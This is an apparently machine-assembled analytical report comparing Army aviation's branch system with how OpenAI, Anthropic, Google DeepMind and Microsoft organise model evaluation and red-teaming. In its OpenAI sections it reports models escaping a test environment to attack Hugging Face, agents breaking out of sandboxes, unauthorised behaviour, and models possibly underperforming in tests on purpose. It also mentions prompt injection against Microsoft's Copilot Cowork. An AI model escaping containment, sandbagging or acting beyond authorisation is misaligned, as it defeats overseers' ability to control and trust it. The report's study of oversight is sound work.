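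Flying had also been getting safer for a long time. The class A accident rate was 6.86 in fiscal 1972, more than two and a half times the rate in the last year before the branch took hold. Cribbins recalls more than 50 major accidents per 100,000 hours in the late 1950s, though the Army may have defined a major accident differently then.

None of the other services acquired an aviation branch in 1983, so they provide a comparison. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* reports that the class A rate for all the services together fell from about 4.3 in 1975 to 1.5 in 1995. The Army's rate fell proportionally more, from 3.52 to 0.83, but 1995 was an unusually good year for the Army, whose rate was 1.64 the year before. Most of the Army's improvement would probably have happened without a branch, although better training at Fort Rucker may have added to it.

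The claim that the branch improved maintenance is harder to check. Tate says aircraft were in far better condition by 2001, but he gives no figures and concedes that modern helicopters are hard to compare with those of the Vietnam era. He partly credits keeping officers, warrant officers and mechanics in one branch under one school. This explanation is reasonable, especially given the 1980 findings about mechanics' jobs, but the Transportation Corps had designed the main remedy before the branch took over.

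### Accidents since 2019

The Army's class A accident rate averaged 0.84 from fiscal 2019 to 2023, well below any rate it achieved in the 1980s. Defense One's *Army aviation was having a bad few years* (2025) reports a rate of 1.9 for fiscal 2024, the highest since 2007. The article gives the number of accidents as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Nine involved Apaches and only one involved a Black Hawk.

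In its data for 2023 and 2024, the Army attributes the class A accidents to 39 "unsafe acts": 24 skill errors, 12 judgment errors and three deliberate departures from procedure. It has also named an ineffective safety culture among the most common causes of its on-duty accidents. Skill and procedure depend on training, so Fort Rucker could not blame another branch's school the way it had in 1982.

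The Army paused routine flying to hold safety discussions in late 2023 and held extra training in 2024. The rate from the April training to the end of the fiscal year was 0.86 (U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center, 2025), about the same as the earlier average. The Army had no serious flight accidents in the first quarter of fiscal 2025. On January 29, 2025, a Black Hawk and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport outside Washington, killing three soldiers and 64 people on the airliner.

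The rise in 2024 extended beyond the Army. AVweb's *Sharp Rise In Serious Military Accidents Last Year* reports that serious accidents per flying hour across the American military were 55 percent higher in fiscal 2024 than four years earlier, and that the Marine Corps' rate had nearly tripled. Something other than the Army's branch system probably contributed to the rise, as it probably did to the fall in accidents across all the services after 1975.

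## OpenAI: a central evaluation team and its reported division in 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was about eight years old when it announced Preparedness, a central team to test its models for catastrophic risks, in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) lists the questions behind the work: how dangerous the most capable models are when misused, how to monitor and guard against those dangers, and what an attacker could do with a stolen model. The Army had flown for 41 years before it gave aviation a branch, so OpenAI looks like an exception to the pattern of late consolidation, although it is less clear how much the team was ever responsible for.

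Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team to evaluate models before the public could use them, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. On December 18, 2023, OpenAI published the team's rulebook, a 27-page Preparedness Framework for scoring each model's risk in several areas. "We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

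### How the framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), issued in April, covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. In a separate document of May 2026 on how it meets new laws, OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

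Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. A model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human guidance. A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

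OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The evaluators try to measure the most the model can do, so they use a version that seldom refuses dangerous requests and give it the best tools available. They still treat the result as a minimum, because an attacker may later find a better method. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI can order deeper work, such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside assessors. A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which explains how somebody could cause severe harm with it and how well the protections work.

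### Who can overrule the evaluators

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger protections, and it is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

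The group cannot block a release. The chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice or decide without it. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was once a member of that committee. By September 2024 he had left, and OpenAI had named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as the committee's chair, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

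General Starry's 1978 letter left the Aviation Center's commander in a similar position. The Safety Advisory Group is better placed, because it normally reviews launches and a board can overrule the chief executive, but it is still an adviser.

The 2025 decision rules do not assign any duties to the Preparedness team by name. Its staff could design tests and supply evidence, but other people had the authority to act on a bad result. Closing the team would therefore not have changed who decides on a release, though it could have affected the quality of the evidence and how hard anyone argued for acting on it.

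OpenAI's leadership also decides whether to change the rules, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes. The 2025 version of the rules stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. OpenAI gave reasons for both changes, including that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was "overall happy" with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. He objected that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering.

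OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The Army's branches had no equivalent clause because they did not have to match a competitor's product.

### Three heads in under three years

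In July 2024, about nine months after the team began, OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". Neither gave figures on staff or budgets.

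Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry but stepped down around March 2025, announcing that he was now "an intern" on a team working on healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that the preparedness work was now shared by several teams dealing with matters such as capabilities, evaluations and safety measures.

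OpenAI had therefore already divided the work by April 2025, more than a year before the reported break-up, though by type of task rather than type of risk. One former employee called the details of safety procedures "very siloed" and said it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A pilot looking for the Army's guidance on air assaults in 1978 might have had similar difficulty.

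In December 2025 OpenAI was searching for a head of Preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival lab. He held the post for about five months. By these dates, the three heads led the team for roughly 22 of the 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI did not publicly announce the departures of Mądry and Candela, so it may also have filled the post during the other eleven months without saying so. Still, a long period without a head is one of the signs of neglect suggested earlier, and it is hard to reconcile with the importance OpenAI gave the subject in its published rules.

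### The changes of July 2026 and the dispute over them

On July 10, 2026, news broke that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work included the preparedness evaluations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She took the new post of vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

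In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which summarises that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

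OpenAI called the change "streamlining", according to Dent's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

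An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

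The other articles about the break-up repeat the Financial Times's account, so they add little support to it. The newspaper and OpenAI both describe separate people in charge of separate risks, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team. The two accounts could both be accurate if the leads and their staff plan their work together under Jain but the old group no longer has its own head and budget.

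The spokesperson named no successor to Scandinaro. Either Jain now runs Preparedness herself, along with the rest of safety, or the team has no head of its own. The Next Web wrote that people inside the teams that ship the product now make decisions about critical risks, but this does not follow from the reported facts. The leads could work inside other safety teams, and OpenAI says that they report up to the head of safety.

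Proponency can be dispersed even under a common superior, as it was when schools that all answered to Starry wrote conflicting aviation manuals. Jain is much closer to the work than Starry was, because safety is her whole job. Her three leads also match the framework's three tracked areas, so no tracked risk obviously lacks an owner. OpenAI has not said whether she requires all three leads to test the same way.

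### The four powers before and after

| Power | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standards | Leadership approved the framework on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; evaluators designed tests under it | The same rules, with a separate lead for each tracked risk | Whether the leads share one testing method |
| Training the people | No known owner | No known owner | Who teaches new evaluators and checks their work |
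| Managing their careers | Preparedness had its own head for some of the time | The leads report to Jain, and the safety teams to Glaese | Who rates evaluators, and how far they can rise |
| Advising the leadership with authority | The Safety Advisory Group advised; the chief executive decided; the board could reverse him | No announced change, though OpenAI plans to revise the framework | Who sits on the group, and how often the leadership rejects its advice |

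OpenAI probably never had a function that fully owned evaluation. The Preparedness team held part of the power over standards, and the Safety Advisory Group had the right to be heard. The group's membership is not public. By April 2025 Agarwal had chaired it for two months, and terms last one year, so someone else may be chair now.

The July changes seem to have affected careers most. Before then, an ambitious evaluator could aim to become head of Preparedness, although the post was not secure. Mądry left it for reasoning research and Candela for healthcare, much as Army officers flew for a few years and then went back to their carrier branches. Scandinaro's new subject is close to one of the three tracked risks, so he may still be working in the specialty. OpenAI has not said whether he is the self-improvement lead its spokesperson mentioned.

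Glaese's double role could help or hurt evaluators. A leader responsible for both research and safety may be reluctant to reward an evaluator whose finding delays her own researchers' model. But she can order those researchers to stop, while a separate head of safety might only be able to ask them to. The effect depends on what the company rewards her for, which is not public either.

Departures don't show whether OpenAI neglected its evaluation staff. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes a "spate" of exits from the safety and alignment teams, but OpenAI was losing senior people across the company as it prepared to go public. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in 2026, including Brad Lightcap, a former operating chief. A higher departure rate among evaluators than among capability staff would be fair evidence of neglect, but nobody has published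 those rates.

### Working beside the engineers or in one team

Brockman's case for integration is serious, because an evaluator who works beside the engineers knows when a training run begins, what changed since the last model and whom to call when a result looks wrong. The Next Web adds that a central office can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on. Timing matters more as models improve, because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, and a team that first sees such a model shortly before launch would be too late.

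OpenAI's new monitoring of training runs shows how close cooperation can work. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If these teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This process monitors live activity rather than running structured tests before release, but it also depends on close contact between the people who find a problem and the people who can stop the activity.

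The argument for a single team is partly that the risks overlap. The framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might break through OpenAI's own safeguards, which would weaken the company's control of every other risk. If the cyber lead found such a model, the biology lead would need to know quickly. All three leads also have to account for the possibility that a model performs worse in a test than in real use, perhaps deliberately. If each group corrects for this differently, their scores won't be comparable.

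The other part of the argument is accountability. When one named team assesses catastrophic risk, employees, reporters and regulators know whom to ask. Under the new arrangement, they can ask Jain, which answers the complaint that nobody is responsible, provided she has the time and authority to answer for all three areas.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because where people work and who sets their standards are separate questions, as they were with the Army's aircraft. Evaluators could work alongside the engineers while one office sets their testing methods, checks their work and decides their promotions. Based on the public statements, OpenAI's present structure could be either this, with Jain's office in the central role, or three specialists who borrow staff and methods from wherever they are placed.

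### One model slowed and another shelved

Soon after the reported break-up, OpenAI twice held back work on safety grounds. It attributed the first slowdown partly to a July 2026 incident in which models under test got out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cited early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

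OpenAI made that finding about Astra on August 7. By August 18 it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also required stronger isolation for Astra's training and tests, and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays", and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. These steps suggest that OpenAI was paying attention to its evaluators.

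Still, the August decision is poor evidence about the new structure. It came about a week after the reported end of the old team, whose members may well have designed the tests that raised concern. In its account, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision or say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. Glaese and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the changes to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This suggests that research leaders were closely involved, but they may not have made the decision.

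It is also unclear how closely OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework called for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said only that Astra "may" be Critical, and it let some of Astra's training and tests continue under the new controls while keeping a significant number of other tasks paused. This could be a sensible way to apply the rule to an uncertain case, or the leadership could equally have been deciding case by case, with the framework as one consideration. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework, which it promised to revise.

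The slowdown did not last long for Astra itself. On September 2, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reported that a forthcoming model needed additional safety measures before launch. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). The release came within five weeks of the August 7 finding, which imposed conditions on the model and perhaps delayed it.

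The second, later case is more relevant to the question of authority, because a bad result from researchers reached the leadership and delayed a product. On September 28, two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain, the head of safety, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

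But the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Preparedness team mainly studied what a model can do in the three tracked areas. In the framework, alignment is mostly a safeguard for models that are already dangerous. The September decision is therefore better evidence of the strength of OpenAI's alignment staff than of the evaluators whose team OpenAI had reportedly divided. Judging by the outline in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, alignment tests have since become a regular step before the company's own employees use a new model.

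OpenAI was also under outside pressure in both months. Altman talked of a voluntary pause with rival labs, which Siddiqui links to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of test environments. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Evaluators may have more influence under such pressure than at quieter times, however the company is organised.

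Judging evaluators' authority by the models a company stops can also mislead, because outsiders see when the evaluators prevailed but seldom when the leadership refused their request for a delay. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI publishes its reasoning when it releases a major model, though it may shorten or redact that reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If OpenAI published each recommendation with the final decision, outsiders could count how often the leadership followed the group's advice.

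David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, was not reassured by the two decisions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he also led the drafting of the current framework. He resigned, and in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, five days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, he argued that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

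Robinson's complaint is compatible with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can hold back a model that fails its tests and still give its testers too little time to find all the model's faults.

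## Who owns evaluation at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each published rules for deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. The rules cover that decision in more detail than they cover who hires, trains and promotes the people whose tests inform it. Job advertisements and company reports fill some of the gaps, but these findings go out of date within months. Anthropic put five versions of its rules into effect between February and July 2026. The evidence below covers only these three companies, so it supports no conclusions about Meta or xAI.

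### Anthropic: one officer and several teams

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, is a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

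An evaluator who thinks a test was too weak can therefore object in writing and expect the objection to reach the board, even if the chief executive rejects it. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers without anyone else's approval. Anthropic's policy requires two people to approve a Risk Report, but it does not specify what happens if they disagree or whom the officer reports to.

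The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to owning evaluation at Anthropic. The officer proposes changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves relevant decisions on development and release, reviews major contracts, interprets unclear rules, receives reports of breaches and monitors whether the work has enough resources. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, traces the post to the first version of the policy, from September 2023. Anthropic was then about two years old, so it gave one person this responsibility far earlier in its history than the Army did.

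But the officer is responsible for a policy on catastrophic risk, which is a narrower job than being responsible for a profession. The listed duties do not include hiring evaluators, teaching them or deciding their promotions. The policy also allows Anthropic to give the post to someone who runs research, which would raise the same doubts as Glaese's double role at OpenAI.

Anthropic's evaluators work in several parts of the company. The Frontier Red Team studies what the most capable models can do in areas such as hacking and autonomous action. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a job advertisement with priorities for 2026, describes a "small, focused technical research team" inside the Policy organisation. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* also places the team there. An evaluator in Policy is less likely to have a manager who wants to release the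 model.

The team may have other work. Its stated goal is to make the whole world safer, and *Lead, Frontier Red Team*, an undated Anthropic advertisement reposted on a job board, lists projects such as finding and patching software flaws and giving policy demonstrations. It is unclear how much of its time the team spends testing Anthropic's own models before release.

Other red-teamers work in Safeguards, the part of Anthropic that handles filters and other protections against misuse. The company advertised a post there on July 10, 2026, in *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026). The scaling policy sets an unusually clear target for a testing team, and one that Anthropic could publicly fail to meet. Anthropic wants its own red-teaming to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting faults.

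The policy also commits Anthropic to systematic alignment assessments, including study of the model's internal workings and red-teaming of the company's own auditing methods. It does not name a team to carry them out. Anthropic's Alignment Science and Frontier Red Team groups have separate blogs, so they probably see themselves as separate, but the policy gives no reporting line for either.

Several groups testing different things could easily produce contradictions like those the Aviation Center found in the Army's manuals in 1982. Anthropic has a protection that the branch schools lacked. Its Risk Report must explain how a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, so whoever writes it must reconcile the groups' findings before anyone can approve it.

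Evaluation depends more on judgement as the tests become less conclusive. In an update log, Anthropic (2026) explains that it decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admits that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the result is close, managers have more room to argue, and the decision depends on the experience and standing of the people who make it, and so partly on whether the company gives them good careers.

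### Google DeepMind: several councils and an unnamed function

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, governs tests for severe risks in models from Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Evaluators run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches that level, staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is now acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must agree before the company releases the model.

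That function can stop a release, but Google does not identify it in the framework. In the one-paragraph section on governance, Google describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". General Starry could have described Army aviation the same way in 1978, when no school was responsible for all of it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

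Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) states that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications that use the models go through central risk reviews and their own forums. Google DeepMind (December 2025) also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that works across teams and reviews their safety assessments. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council advises on long-term opportunities and risks, and includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

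The Launch Review forum is probably the governance function in the framework, or part of it. If so, DeepMind has a specific forum where a bad result can stop a model. How strong a check this is depends on who attends. Evaluators would have much more influence if the head of evaluation had a vote than if product leaders read a summary of the evaluators' results.

For chemical, biological and other misuse risks, the framework requires adequate deployment safeguards only before Google releases a model outside the company. Google's own staff can use the model, and developers can continue to work on it, without this check. For models that could speed up AI research, the check also covers high-risk uses inside the company.

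Google and Anthropic differ on who may accept a risk on the grounds that rivals already pose it. Google lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the ordinary considerations for its governance function. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report. An evaluator who disagreed with the argument would have two more groups to persuade at Anthropic.

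Google has specialist testing teams, which suggests that it does not leave all testing to the people who built the model. In 2025, its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in which testers tried to misuse systems that handle text, audio, images and video. A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of system, such as advanced agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

But the work Google describes for them mainly concerns harmful content, child safety and new products. Neither the framework nor the progress report appears to identify the team that runs the early warning evaluations, which are the closest equivalent to OpenAI's Preparedness work. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) signed Google's announcement of the framework's third version, but that does not show who manages the evaluators.

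### Microsoft: a central red team and a common rulebook

Microsoft's central AI Red Team is older than the published safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft dates the team to 2018, when Ram Shankar Siva Kumar brought cybersecurity experts together to look for weaknesses in AI. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives 2019 and quotes him recalling how few people worked in the field. A separate group under Forough Poursabzi studied whether generative AI could harm people, and the two groups later joined forces.

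The merged team has not always been large enough for the work. Before releasing its Bing chatbot, Microsoft gathered dozens of security and responsible AI experts from different departments, who spent hundreds of hours attacking it.

Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* describes a red team that tests for risks ranging from biological weapons to systems that escape human control. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as much testing as the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). It still cannot test everything. In the year to June 2026, the company's experts reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The periods only partly overlap, but if each operation had covered a different product or feature, the red team would have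 tested about one in 25.

Product teams therefore do much of the testing. One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. Staff from the Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews high-risk products, worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main dangers, including that hidden instructions in a document or web page might take control of the agent. The team building Cowork then ran its own tests, based partly on those dangers, and added protections such as asking users to approve sensitive actions. Microsoft released the product to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Cowork also had to go through a central review.

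All of this work comes under the Responsible AI Standard, a company-wide rulebook that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite during the past year. It sets requirements for assessing models, platforms and applications, and adds more for cases such as agents. Microsoft has unified its rules without moving all its testers into one office, an option Starry also had in 1978.

Separate teams can still end up testing in different ways. After launching its first image generator in autumn 2025, the Microsoft AI group built its own platform for safety tests, which it used on the next version in spring 2026. Microsoft describes the platform as a complement to central testing and adds the platform's tests to a wider library. That should help, provided somebody checks that the tests give comparable results.

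Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) covers the most capable models. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. They receive a recommendation and assessments of the model from before and after staff added safeguards. They must also judge whether the assessments were a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft promises to pause development and release if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

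The framework gives the AI Red Team no veto and no fixed part in that decision. Its one requirement for independence from the developers is that the experts who decide whether to bring in outside testers must not belong to the team that built the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. A serious problem can therefore reach the company's leaders, but the red team may need other people to raise it with them.

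Microsoft's red team resembles an Army branch more than any other group at these companies does, since it has its own specialists and serves many users. But it lacks some of a branch's powers. Many people across Microsoft wrote the Standard, and Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, reviews changes to the frontier framework. Fast Company calls the red team a security team, which suggests that different people are in charge of the testers and the main rulebook.

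### The four powers compared

| Company and date of evidence | Writing the standards | Training the people | Managing their careers | Advising the leadership with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy; the board approves it. No known single owner of test methods | Mentored fellowships in AI safety research; no known course for evaluators | Frontier Red Team in Policy, other red-teamers in Safeguards; some lead posts; no known common ladder | Experts draft the Risk Report; the chief executive and the officer decide; the board and the trust receive the internal comments |
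| Google DeepMind, December 2025 to April 2026 | The framework sets thresholds; owner of test methods unknown | Unknown | Specialist testing teams; reporting lines and ladder unknown | The Launch Review forum approves models; evaluators' part in it unknown |
| Microsoft, February to mid-2026 | One company-wide Standard; some product teams add their own tests | Central courses, mostly for people who build products | A central red team with at least one director; other testers in product teams; ladder unknown | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide on frontier models |
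| Meta | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| xAI | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

### Titles, pay and training

Career management is the power with the least public evidence. None of the three companies' frameworks gives the number of evaluators or a route for promotion, and the companies do not appear to publish figures on how many staff move between evaluation and capability work. Anthropic describes its Frontier Red Team as "small" in advertisements, which is the nearest thing to a headcount for that team.

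Anthropic advertises most Frontier Red Team jobs for research engineers and research scientists, as in *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*. In its scaling policy, the company uses the same two titles for the staff an AI would have to replace before AI research counted as fully automated. Evaluators therefore seem to share the general research titles, whereas the Army's warrant officers had their own rank.

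Shared titles should make it easier for evaluators to move to a capability team and back. They could also put evaluators in the position of the artillery captain, if promotion depends on the kind of results capability researchers produce. Anthropic's advertisements don't make clear whether it does.

Evaluators at Anthropic can evidently reach senior posts, manage other evaluators and earn a great deal. One senior post is *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Hardware Lead)*. Another is head of the cyber team, advertised at $485,000 to $690,000 a year for someone with at least eight years' experience, who would hire and direct the researchers and help shape security decisions across the company. It is unknown whether the leader of a capability team earns more or has a better chance of further promotion.

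Newcomers can enter through a fellowship. For groups starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered mentors, $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers. The fellowship is a research apprenticeship, and a fellow might learn a lot about evaluation from the right mentor, but it is not a standard course that all new evaluators take and are tested on.

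Microsoft has the most extensive training of the three. It introduced learning paths for different roles in 2026, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on identifying threats to AI agents. Its red team's public site offers guides and a course on AI security. Most of this training is for people who build or use AI products. It is more like teaching infantry commanders what helicopters can do than like flight school. The TRADOC Review found that kind of teaching lacking in 1982.

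Red-teamers at Microsoft can also reach senior rank. Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* introduces Tori Westerhoff as a principal director on the AI Red Team. One senior title does not show that there is an established career path, though, and a tester in a product team may have no route to that post.

A formal career track may be hard to write at this stage. CyberMaterial's summary of the CSO Online article describes a fast-growing specialty whose members still disagree about what the job involves. The Army could at least define an aviator's progress by the aircraft he had flown and the units he had commanded.

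### Are evaluators scattered without an owner?

The premise makes one claim about where evaluators work and another about who answers for them, and it holds in part at Anthropic. Evaluation is spread over several groups, and no office is known to hold all four powers. But the Frontier Red Team sits in Policy and the other red-teamers in Safeguards, so neither group works for the people making the model more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has real authority over what happens after a bad result. If Anthropic has a weakness, it is more likely to be in evaluators' training, careers and common methods than in their access to the leadership.

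The premise does not hold for Microsoft. Many testers work in product teams, which is consistent with the premise, but they have a common rulebook, central reviewers and a specialist red team to call on. Microsoft still falls short of having one function that fully owns evaluation, because its standards and its red-teamers seem to have different heads and its career arrangements are mostly unknown. It may have gone further than the others because of its size. With thousands of product reviews a year, staff who have never met need written rules, while a small team at Anthropic can settle a disagreement over method in an afternoon.

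Outsiders cannot tell who owns evaluation at Google DeepMind. Given its specialist teams and Launch Review forum, someone probably owns at least some of it. But the staff who test for severe risks, who matter most to this question, could work in one central safety team or in several groups close to the model builders, and the published framework is compatible with either. Google could largely settle the question by naming the team, its head and that person's place in the Launch Review forum.

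There is no verdict here on Meta or xAI because their arrangements have not been examined. CyberMaterial lists dedicated AI red teams at Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but not at Meta or xAI. Their omission is not evidence that they lack such teams, since a news summary may have named only the best-known examples.

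## Standards and working conditions in evaluation and red-teaming

Two red teams can attack the same AI model and produce results that can't be compared, because they share few rules about how to attack it or what counts as a success. Red-teaming practices "vary widely" and have few established standards, according to a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If standards are lacking because nobody is responsible for the work, a lab could follow the Army and put one office in charge. That would help much less if nobody yet knows how to test these models well.

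### What testers disagree about

The CSET researcher examined 23 tools and other resources, found through contacts in the field, but did not watch red teams at work. Eighteen could run tests directly on a model, and the other five helped testers in other ways, such as generating prompts. Some tools come with a fixed set of attacks. These are quick to run but go out of date unless a developer adds new attacks, and many of the tools had no active developer. Others require testers to supply their own attacks and some of the code. One is Inspect, made by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Two teams that choose different tools may find different faults in the same model.

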